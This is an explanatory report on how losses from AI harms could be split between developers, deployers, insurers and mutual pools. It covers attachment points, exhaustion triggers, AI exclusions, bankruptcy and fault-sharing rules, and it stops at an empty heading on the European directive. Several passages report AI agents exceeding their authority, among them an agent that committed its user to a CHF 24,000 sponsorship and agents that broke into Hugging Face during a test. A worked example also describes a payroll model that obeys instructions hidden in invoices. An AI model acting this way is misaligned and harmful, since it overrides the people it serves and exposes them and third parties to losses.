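# Loss-allocation waterfalls and mutual compensation funds for harms caused by AI systems

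## How a loss is divided into layers

A loss-allocation waterfall sets in advance who will pay if an AI system harms someone, in what order, and up to what amount. The second party pays only if the loss is larger than the first party's share, the third only if it is larger than the first two shares combined, and so on. One of the parties can be a pool, meaning a fund or mutual insurer through which firms in one industry pay for each other's losses. Shipowners and nuclear operators have used such arrangements for decades, but those for AI are mostly still proposals.

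Courts currently decide who must pay the victim of an AI harm. The harm usually involves both a developer, which builds the AI model or system, and a deployer, which uses it in a product, a service or its own internal work. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that both companies shape what the model does and that there are few precedents for deciding which of them owes the damages. Victims also struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). No jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This affects safety as well as compensation, because a company that could cheaply prevent a harm has little reason to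 do so if someone else pays for it.

Lawmakers can shorten disputes over who is liable by channelling, a rule that places all legal liability for a kind of harm on one named party. As Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, that party can usually still recover money from others in the supply chain. (Trout, the lead author, works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, which may influence his recommendation of insurance.) A waterfall is therefore still needed to settle whose money pays for the loss, since channelling only settles whom the victim sues.

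### One loss, three layers

Suppose a defect in an AI model causes $700 million of harm and a court holds the developer liable for all of it. The developer pays the first $50 million, called its retention, from its own money. An insurance company pays the next $250 million. The last $400 million comes from a pool that the developer and other AI companies belong to, which would have paid up to $1 billion.

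Two numbers describe each layer above the retention. The attachment point is the size of loss at which the layer starts to pay; Munich Re's *Reinsurance Glossary* has much the same definition. The limit is the most the layer will pay. Here the insurance attaches at $50 million with a limit of $250 million, and the pool attaches at $300 million with a limit of $1 billion. For a loss of size X, a layer with attachment point A and limit L pays

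min(L, max(0, X − A)).

If X is $700 million, the loss exceeds the insurer's attachment point by $650 million, but the insurer pays only $250 million, its limit. The loss exceeds the pool's attachment point by $400 million, and the pool pays all of that.

Policy terms can leave gaps between layers. As Trout and colleagues explain, a retention of this kind normally does not count toward the policy limit, so the insurer's $250 million comes on top of the developer's $50 million. But the limit typically covers all claims in a year. If one accident used up the limit and a second that year cost $200 million, the developer would bear the entire second loss, because the insurer would have nothing left to pay and the loss would be too small to reach the pool.

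The pool can also sit below the insurance. Shipowners own insurers called clubs, which put their shared pool near the bottom. Under the 2026/27 terms that one club, Skuld, describes in *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27*, each club keeps the first $10 million of a claim, the clubs share the next $90 million, and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) covers the $2.25 billion above that, with another $1 billion of overspill cover on top. A $700 million shipping claim would therefore cost the shared pool $90 million and the reinsurance $600 million. For AI, *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes using the industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, while Trout and colleagues propose a mutual for catastrophes. A low pool handles routine claims, from which its members learn a good deal about each other, whereas a high pool may go years without paying anything.

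### Moving the attachment point

If the pool's attachment point rises from $300 million to $500 million and nothing else changes, the pool pays $200 million of the same loss instead of $400 million. Its other members save $200 million, the insurer pays the same as before, and the developer owes an extra $200 million because nobody covers losses between $300 million and $500 million. The developer could buy more insurance for that gap, in which case an insurer would pay the $200 million and charge a premium for the coverage.

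If the developer is rich, this makes no difference to the victims. But suppose it has only $200 million apart from its insurance. It now owes $250 million, so it goes bankrupt and leaves the victims $50 million short. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it owes and so bears only part of the cost of the harm. A large enough accident can make even a large firm judgment-proof, and a much smaller one can do the same to a small firm. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes a chatbot company that failed while families were suing it over teenagers' deaths and self-harm.

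A pool can deal with this through an exhaustion trigger, a rule that it pays only after the responsible firm's own means are used up. The attachment point then moves with the firm's wealth. In the example, the developer pays its whole $200 million, the insurer pays $250 million and the pool pays the remaining $250 million. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) takes this rule from the state funds that protect American policyholders when an insurer fails, and compares the firm's solvency to a deductible.

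A liability cap ends victims' claims above a set amount, which the top layer's limit does not do. If the loss under the original layers is $1.5 billion, the developer, insurer and pool together pay $1.3 billion. The pool has reached its limit, but the victims still have a legal claim against the developer for the other $200 million, though the developer may be unable to pay it. A liability cap of $1.3 billion would extinguish that claim, and the victims would bear the $200 million themselves unless the state had promised a backstop, which is a commitment to pay losses above what the private layers can bear. Trout and colleagues argue that governments are already the backstop for very large losses because they cannot credibly refuse a rescue, and that making the promise openly would at least let them ask for premiums or security measures in exchange.

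### When one defect causes many losses

So far the $700 million has been a single loss, but AI harms may be spread across many firms. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could hurt the customers of many deployers at once. Losses at different firms that come from one defect or event are called a common-cause loss.

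Whether the contract counts these as one loss or many can matter more than any of the figures in it. Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurance Terminology* describes clauses that combine several accidents into one, so that only one retention and one limit apply. Suppose the $700 million consists of ten losses of $70 million at ten deployers, all of them the developer's responsibility. If the contract counts them as one loss, the developer owes $50 million, as before. If it counts them separately, the developer owes a $50 million retention on each, or $500 million in total. The insurer pays the remaining $200 million, and the billion-dollar pool pays nothing because no single loss reaches $300 million. The developer with $200 million would be bankrupt, and its victims would be $300 million short.

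### Where the pool's money comes from

An outside insurer and a mutual can offer the same policy, but the risk ends up in different places. Investors own the outside insurer. They keep the profit if accidents are rare and bear the loss if they are not. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes an AI version as companies insuring each other. A developer that buys outside insurance moves risk out of the industry. One that joins a mutual exchanges some of its own risk for some of its rivals', and so acquires an interest in how careful they are. (A third arrangement, the captive, is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. It shares nothing with anybody.)

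Whoever sets the prices should have their own capital at risk in the scheme. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, who pay for crash-safety ratings and want them to be accurate because they would pay more in claims if the ratings were wrong. An auditor who only collects a fee has less to lose from grading too generously.

The members of a pool can pay in beforehand or wait for a retrospective call, a payment they owe only after a loss has happened. Suppose eight other members share the same $400 million equally. If they paid in beforehand, each has already put $50 million into the fund, whereas with a call each now receives a bill for $50 million that it may have spent on computing power. Calls are cheaper for the members in quiet years, but the victims depend on all eight companies being able to pay when billed, and a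 common-cause loss may have hit several of them too.

Under equal shares, a reckless member pays the same as a careful one. The usual remedy is a risk-based contribution, which rises with the member's own measured risk or loss record, but risk is hard to measure. Friedman suggests a formula that uses computing power, the number of parameters in a firm's models and revenue from AI. All three mainly track size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same as before. Trout concedes that crude measures like these do not reward precautions, but argues that premiums would still rise as a company did more of the risky activity, and that this would slow the industry somewhat. That seems right, but it is a weaker incentive than a premium that falls when a firm takes more care.

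### Proven claims and no-fault payments

The pool in the example pays only because a court has already found the developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold AI firms liable, the firms have little reason to fear sharing the liability. Such a pool helps a victim who wins against a defendant that cannot pay, but not one who cannot prove the case.

A no-fault fund helps that second victim because it pays people who meet set criteria without proof that anyone was careless. It may also require less proof of causation. In the US vaccine injury fund, roughly 60% of awards are settlements that leave open whether the vaccine caused the injury, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). As a result, a payment may reveal little about who should have done what differently, and it gives the responsible firm no reason to change unless somebody charges the cost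 back to that firm. Trout also uses "no-fault" for liability rules that make a firm pay whether or not it was negligent. Because the firm itself pays under those rules, the effect on its incentives is nearly the opposite.

### Three aims that pull apart

Each of these schemes is meant to pay victims, keep firms solvent where that is useful, and keep them careful. The example of the developer with $200 million shows how hard it is to do all three. The table shows the result of the $700 million loss under each arrangement, in millions of dollars.

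| Arrangement | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Pool pays | Victims receive | Developer survives? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Insurance but no pool | 200 | 250 | 0 | 450 | No |
| Pool attaches at $300 million | 50 | 250 | 400 | 700 | Yes |
| Pool attaches at $500 million | 200 | 250 | 200 | 650 | No |
| Pool with exhaustion trigger | 200 | 250 | 250 | 700 | No |

The original pool, attaching at $300 million, does best for the victims and the developer, but it is also the most exposed to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Once a loss passes $50 million, the developer pays nothing more until it passes $1.3 billion, so apart from higher premiums later, it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $1 billion. The exhaustion trigger gives the developer that reason and still pays the victims in full, but the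 company does not survive.

Sometimes a firm's failure is a loss to the public. Friedman gives the examples of a firm close to a safety breakthrough and one whose staff and assets would go to a less scrupulous buyer. For such cases he suggests letting the pool pay earlier, perhaps as a loan that the firm must repay over time. But every failing AI company would then have a reason to claim it was close to a safety breakthrough, and somebody would have to decide which ones to believe.

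The baseline for comparison is the table's first row, where a developer without a pool pays $200 million and its victims absorb $250 million. Any sharing of losses looks bad for safety if the baseline is instead an ideal world in which every firm pays for all the harm it does. Friedman argues that moral hazard already exists without a pool, with the public bearing the cost, and that a pool would shift the cost to rival firms, which can do something about it. With an exhaustion trigger, the developer in the example pays the same amount as it would without a pool, whatever the size of the loss. A pool that attaches at $300 million, however, cuts its payment from $200 million to $50 million.

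Those are only the direct payments. Rivals who might have to pay could monitor the developer more closely than its victims could, or they might not monitor it at all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance makes firms safer only when the insurer's pricing and monitoring increase care by more than the cover reduces it. He thinks mutuals have the best record at this and expects national compensation funds to be the worst. Whether sharing losses would make AI firms less careful than they are today therefore depends on how firms behave once losses are shared and on how much of their own harm they can pay for now.

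## What AI harms have cost and who has been able to pay

Nobody has a complete count of the harm AI has done so far. One of the fullest attempts is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, the paper takes harms from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, and lawsuits from a separate Database of AI Litigation. For generative AI alone, the kind that produces text, images and other content, it counts 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits.

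The incidents and the lawsuits mostly involve different harms. Misinformation and deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) make up 599 of the incidents, or 84%. But 150 of the lawsuits, or 60%, allege that developers violated intellectual property rights or trained their models improperly. Most people depicted in deepfakes have not sued anyone, although publishers and authors have filed many lawsuits.

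Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers rarely appear in either the copyright or the deepfake cases. The types of case explain much of this. Copyright suits over training name the developer because the developer trained the model. The person behind a deepfake is usually a fraudster using a common tool, whom the victim may never find. A deployer would appear if, for example, its chatbot misled a customer, but many such harms are too small to sue over, and the customer may not know that AI was involved.

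### How the count changes with the source

Intellectual property cases make up a smaller share of a larger collection of lawsuits. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, is a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the insurance startup Testudo. It counts more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with filings up 137% in the last year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent cases are 11.9% of these and copyright cases 11.2%, or a little over 160 lawsuits together, which is close to RAND's 150. So the two collections may contain roughly the same number of intellectual property cases, while Gallagher Re's has about 540 others and RAND's has 99.

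The difference between the two counts matters for setting premiums. In RAND's count, the typical AI lawsuit is about how a developer trained its model, a risk most deployers do not run. In Gallagher Re's count, such cases are a minority, and the report concludes that deployers of other companies' AI bear most of the risk. Testudo sells insurance against AI lawsuits, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the narrower count could equally be missing cases.

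Court records are also incomplete. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares 559 American federal court opinions involving AI with recorded incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems account for 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up 15% of the incidents, while the nearest category of opinions makes up less than 5%. Federal opinions also exclude cases in state courts, where many injury cases begin, and cases that settle before a judge writes an opinion.

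*AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held has noticed litigation shifting from how companies build AI systems to how the systems act in use. Deployers may therefore appear in more cases, and a loss history dominated by training disputes would be a poor guide to future claims.

### What the harms have cost

The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history. According to S&P Global, the authors had accused the company of pirating about half a million books to train its chatbot. The settlement comes to roughly $3,000 a book. Because the case involved a deliberate business practice rather than an accident, it shows how large a developer's liability can be but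 not what a malfunctioning agent might cost.

Other known losses are much smaller. S&P Global also describes a 2024 fraud in which a deepfaked video call persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Testudo put the median award in settled AI cases at $4 million, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025). That median leaves out the many settlements whose terms are secret. It could be too low, because companies have reason to hide large payments, or too high, because nobody bothers to publicize most small ones.

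The worst outcomes have become more serious, though. Trout and colleagues contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. They worry that AI agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability.

Insurers' own records, which should be the best source on costs, have the same problem. AI is the second-biggest worry in the annual business risk ranking by Allianz, a large insurer, but it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says insurers record the losses under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, and most have no system for tracking AI's part in them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Employees also use AI tools without telling anyone. Michael Daum of Allianz calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but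 the numbers would look the same if businesses were overestimating the risk.

### Insurance that does not mention AI

Most of the insurance layer for AI consists of policies that insurers wrote for other risks and that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. It may account for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

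Experts disagree about how reliably silent cover would pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats today's broad business policies as generally covering AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, and that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. Romanosky and Robinson are more cautious. They think a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it, but that a dispute is more likely.

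Insurers have been reluctant to settle the question. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. Each would involve different policies, but *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that their report does not specify which. Silent cover probably works well enough for a $100,000 claim that is cheaper to pay than to fight. It is less reliable for a $250 million claim, and anyone designing a waterfall needs to know in advance whether that layer exists.

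### The spread of exclusions

Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one excludes. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from a business's general liability insurance. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to the separate insurance for a firm's products and finished work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

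All three apply only to generative AI, so harm done by a conventional credit-scoring model, for example, would presumably remain covered. The insurer Berkley's exclusion is much broader. It applies to any use, development or deployment of AI, and even to statements about it. If investors sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do, a policy with this exclusion would not cover the claim.

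More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. AIG, Berkley and Great American are among those that sought permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. An insurer that gets permission to use an exclusion may still not use it. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wordings, but Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, took the filings as a sign that adoption would follow.

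If exclusions do spread, they will remove a layer from the waterfall without reducing the liability. In the earlier example, a developer with $200 million causes a $700 million loss. Suppose its $250 million insurance policy now excludes AI. A pool that attaches at $300 million still pays $400 million, but the developer owes the first $300 million and can pay only $200 million, so its victims are left $100 million short. With an exhaustion trigger, the victims are paid in full, but the pool's payment doubles from $250 million to $500 million. Such a pool would take on whatever the insurers dropped, so its members ought to ask about exclusions before agreeing to a price.

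### The first dedicated AI policies

Some insurers, by contrast, are adding cover for AI risks. Munich Re covers developers and deployers for many kinds of failure, including biased or invented outputs. Since late 2024, AXA XL has covered firms that build their own AI applications for risks such as poisoned training data. The cyber insurer Coalition added much narrower cover in March 2024, extending its policies to security failures that involve AI and to deepfake payment fraud. The specialists Armilla and AIUC, Trout's employer, sell standalone AI policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) maps 26 products and exclusions, including a policy for small businesses that a Munich Re subsidiary launched in March 2026.

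The highest limits on the new policies are $25–50 million per customer, according to CSIS, compared with $250 million for the insurer's layer in the running example. Trout and colleagues think one company could get total cover of several billion dollars by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, standards and testing.

The large developers have bought more insurance than that, though not enough. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is apparently capped at around $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet and was considering using investors' money for future settlements. These are press reports rather than company filings. If they are right, a policy like OpenAI's would have paid at most about a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's, and only if its wording covered that kind of claim.

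Insurers have clear reasons to hold back. In the CSIS analysis, generative AI outright fails three of the nine tests that the industry uses to judge whether a risk is insurable. Insurers cannot bound the largest possible loss, do not know how often losses will occur, and cannot see which models their customers run or how customers control those models. The third problem seems the easiest to fix, since insurers could require customers to disclose this information as a condition of cover. Developers also limit their liability in contracts with deployers, which moves some of the uninsured loss onto firms that may have even less cover.

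### Character.AI's victims

Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, while families were suing it. It is the clearest example so far of a developer that may prove judgment-proof. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), but the sale still needed the court's approval.

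That $32 million is not reserved for injured people. An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral are paid first from the proceeds, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers, and some taxes and wages. People with injury claims usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. Suppose, for illustration, that $20 million remains and the unsecured claims total $100 million. Each unsecured creditor then receives 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid $4 million claim gets $800,000.

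The families could recover more than this if Character.AI had liability insurance that covers their claims, because the insurer may owe them up to the policy limit regardless of the platform's sale price. A family that also sued a solvent company can usually continue against that company. But the buyer of a bankrupt firm's assets normally takes them free of old claims. Character.AI says its service will keep running, so the business can go on earning money for its new owner while the injured are left with claims against a company that has sold its assets.

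The Character.AI case shows how quickly a high valuation can disappear. A rule that based a developer's ability to pay on its last funding round would have badly overestimated what the company's victims could collect. The rule should be based on cash, insurance and assets that could be sold in a crisis. This is only one case, however, and the company blamed operational problems as well as legal ones, so it is not a pure example of liability destroying a firm. There is also no evidence that its managers took less care because they expected to be unable to pay.

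### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

Trout applies a version of this test to the larger companies, asking which would become insolvent if a court suddenly held them liable for $20 billion. He chose that amount because he thinks it is about the most that private insurers could cover for a single company. The table gives his mid-2025 figures in billions of dollars.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Valuation | Could it pay? |
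|---|---:|---:|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Hundreds, each | Low thousands, each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | 3.7 | 300 | Only by raising money |
| Anthropic | About 2 | About 60 | Only by raising money |
| xAI | 0.1 | 80 | More likely than the other startups |
| Scale AI | About 0.9 | About 13 | Probably not |
| Mistral | About 0.03 | About 6 | Probably not |

The startups' main assets are software, reputation and staff, which are hard to turn into cash for victims. Employees can leave, and a company's brand is worth little just after it has caused a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic might persuade investors to put in more money, but Trout accepts that investors might pull out instead, and then even OpenAI could quickly go bankrupt.

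These finances are already out of date. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion, nearly as much as its yearly revenue in the table, and stayed in business. That is some evidence that it can absorb a large liability, though $20 billion is about 13 times as much. Trout was optimistic about xAI because of its supercomputer and the wealth of its owner, Elon Musk. But shareholders are not normally liable for their company's debts, so Musk would have had to volunteer the money. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Victims' access to SpaceX's money would depend on how the two businesses are legally separated.

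Trout concludes from this, to his surprise, that being judgment-proof is not the main reason AI companies might take too little care. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he thinks the race for market share matters more. That is plausible for the largest companies but less convincing for the startups, since by his account several of them could not pay, and they would gain the most from a pool that paid on their behalf. His conclusion also depends on the $20 billion figure. Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage, which would leave far more companies unable to pay, like the smaller startups.

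### Many losses at once

By one estimate, three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one provider's mistake could cause losses at many companies at once. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a thousand such losses from one AI provider's mistake. A thousand would total $400–500 billion. That is over a third of the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion and which also has to cover claims from hurricanes and car crashes.

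That scenario probably overstates how far one defect would spread. Customers of the same provider use different versions of its models, give them different tasks and add different safeguards. A defect that ruins one customer may be harmless to another, so a provider's share of deployments can't be treated as its share of losses. No one has yet observed a catastrophic AI loss of this kind, so estimates of its size rely on scenarios and comparisons with other industries. The absence of such a loss is weak evidence of safety, because companies have been giving agents important work for only a short time.

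Many companies could also incur losses at the same time without any technical failure. Romanosky and Robinson describe a "legal shock", in which a court ruling makes an existing practice unlawful for many companies at once. The copyright cases come closest to this, since authors and publishers are making similar accusations against several developers. A pool whose members all trained their models in the same way would receive its claims when every member was short of money.

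Few insurers seem ready for either sort of common-cause loss. Trout and colleagues report that almost half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses surveyed said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at an upstream model provider. This is sensible advice for an insurer trying to stay solvent, but it means a deployer could buy dedicated AI insurance and still have no cover when its provider's model fails.

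### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in a case that may help settle who pays when AI agents do something nobody asked for. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the court agrees, other developers will find it harder to argue that an agent's unexpected behavior was nobody's fault.

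However, the case is a limited test of compensation. The plaintiff is the state rather than Hugging Face, so any penalties could go to the state, and liability policies often exclude penalties. The case is also likely to be simpler than most future ones because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. If a customer had been running them, the court would also have to decide how much the customer owed.

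## How to divide the first loss between developer and deployer

When a developer and a deployer are both involved in a harm, the rule for dividing the damage between them decides whose retention and whose insurance pay first. Economists usually recommend putting the loss on the "cheapest avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to pay for the precaution. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in 1970.

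The rule gives a clear answer when only one side could have done much to prevent the loss. Suppose a hospital uses a model that recommends a dangerous dose for one rare combination of drugs. The hospital tested the model on ordinary cases and could not see how the developer had trained it, so it had no realistic way to find the flaw, and the developer should pay. Now suppose a payroll company connects a sound model to its clients' bank accounts and lets it pay any invoice without approval, and the model pays $10 million on a fraudster's convincing fake. The payroll company, as the deployer, should pay for this loss because it could have asked an employee to approve large payments at very little cost, while the developer may not have known about the connection at all.

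In many cases, both the developer and the deployer could have prevented the loss. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organizers he could not pay, and ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. The agent's developer could have made it ask before committing to a payment, and Heyneman could have told it not to spend anything.

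When both the developer and the deployer can reduce harm, making one of them pay for all of it leaves the other with no financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a product causes an average of $10 million of harm a year. Better testing by the developer would halve the harm, as would an approval step at the deployer, and each costs $1.5 million. With both precautions, the harm falls to $2.5 million and the total cost is $5.5 million, compared with $6.5 million with only one, so both companies should take precautions. But even if they split the harm equally, the deployer has no financial reason to add the approval step. Once the developer has done its testing, the step prevents another $2.5 million of harm, but the deployer saves only half of that, $1.25 million, which is less than the step costs.

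A rule based on fault can do better. If a company that skips a worthwhile precaution must pay for all the harm, a deployer without an approval step owes $5 million a year. A deployer with the step spends $1.5 million on it and owes at most $2.5 million, so adding the step saves money. The same reasoning applies to the developer. This works only if the court can tell what each company did and what it should have done.

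*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that research on AI liability tends to find that developers are the cheapest avoiders and that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That seems right for hidden flaws like the hospital's. It is less convincing for the payroll company, because the more a model can do by itself, the more it matters who gave it access to the bank accounts.

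### Four rules for the same loss

Suppose the payroll company's developer was also partly at fault, because it knew the model obeyed instructions hidden in invoices but warned no one. A court puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the deployer, which has only $2 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, who finally bears the $10 million loss under four rules. Only the last rule assumes the deployer has insurance.

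| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Deployer's insurer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each company pays its share of fault | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Joint and several liability | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Channelling to the developer alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deployer's insurer pays first, then recovers | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Dividing the loss by fault makes each company liable in proportion to its carelessness, but the victims lose $5 million because the deployer cannot pay. The court also has to measure each company's share. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests holding developers responsible for a model's general tendencies and known failures, deployers for the application, audience and safeguards they choose, and users for their instructions. Its author, Martin Hilbert, concedes that the shares are hard to prove when different companies supply the data, train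 the model, adapt it and deploy it. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log of instructions and actions to find where it departed from its assigned task. That would help in a case like Heyneman's, although the company that kept the log will often be a defendant.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victims the full amount, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. The developer pays $10 million and recovers only the $2 million that the deployer has, so it bears 80% of the loss for 30% of the fault. This is harsh, but it gives developers a reason to ask whether their customers have insurance, which they are better able to do than victims are. It could also lead them to turn away small customers.

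Channelling all liability to the developer means victims don't have to argue about how much each company owes. But if the developer has no right to recover from the deployer, as in this row, the deployer pays nothing even though it left out the approval step.

The fourth rule does well partly because it assumes insurance. Dividing the loss by fault would also pay victims in full under the same insurance policy. The advantage of having the insurer pay first is that victims deal with one known company and do not have to wait while it argues with the developer.

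### How Britain handles automated vehicles

Britain has adopted this fourth rule for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting injuries and property damage. People inside or outside the vehicle can claim without showing whether the software, a sensor or poor maintenance was to blame, though the insurer can pay less to people who helped cause their own injuries.

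Once a judgment or settlement has fixed the amount, anyone else who was liable to the victim has the same liability to the insurer, so the insurer can pursue the manufacturer if bad software caused the crash. The owner also has a reason to be careful, because an insurer may refuse to cover an insured person's own injuries if they resulted from forbidden software changes or from failing to install an update that the person should have known was critical for safety. In those cases the insurer must still pay third parties, but the policy can let it recover the money from the owner.

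These provisions have been in force since April 2021, but there is little experience of how they work. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* says that much of the wider system for self-driving vehicles depends on regulations that the government is introducing in 2026 and 2027. The last layer of the British waterfall is an industry pool, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund and which already compensates victims of uninsured drivers. It will act as insurer of last resort, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*.

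This would be difficult to copy for other AI systems because it relies on compulsory motor insurance. Most deployers have no duty to insure against AI harms, and many insurers are adding exclusions for them. The Act also does not cover purely financial losses, so a direct copy would not help the payroll company's clients.

### What contracts change

A contract between the developer and deployer can change who bears the loss in the end. It may include an indemnity, which is one company's promise to cover the other's liability, or a cap on what one company can claim from the other.

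Model providers have offered generous indemnities for copyright claims but not for much else. By early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. The promises had conditions. Microsoft, for example, required customers to keep its content filters on. For most other claims, OpenAI's business terms from 2023 and Anthropic's from 2024 limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Providers revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

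Suppose the payroll company paid its developer $300,000 over the year, and the company's insurer has paid the victims $10 million. If the insurer's claim rests on the contract, a cap like this would reduce its recovery from $3 million to $300,000. The British Act largely avoids this problem because the insurer takes over the victim's claim against the manufacturer, and a victim who was not a party to the contract never agreed to a cap.

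The Future of Life Institute complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its summary names no specific contract. The twelve-month caps support its complaint, though the copyright indemnities shift liability toward developers. Deployers also pass losses on. For example, JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

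Moving a loss by contract can be fair and efficient. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, favour giving developers, users and the firms between them wide freedom to allocate liability, and argue that these parties will allocate it better if they know more about the model. A payroll company controls the payments, so it could sensibly accept a liability cap in return for a lower price. The hospital could not judge what a cap was worth because it could not have known about the flaw.

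Weil and Arnold make an exception for harm to outsiders, who have no contract with either company. A patient who received a dangerous dose had no chance to ask for a safer model or a lower price. If the two companies could decide the patient's rights between themselves, they would both gain by putting all the liability on whichever had less money, and the patient would bear whatever that company couldn't pay.

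### The European directive

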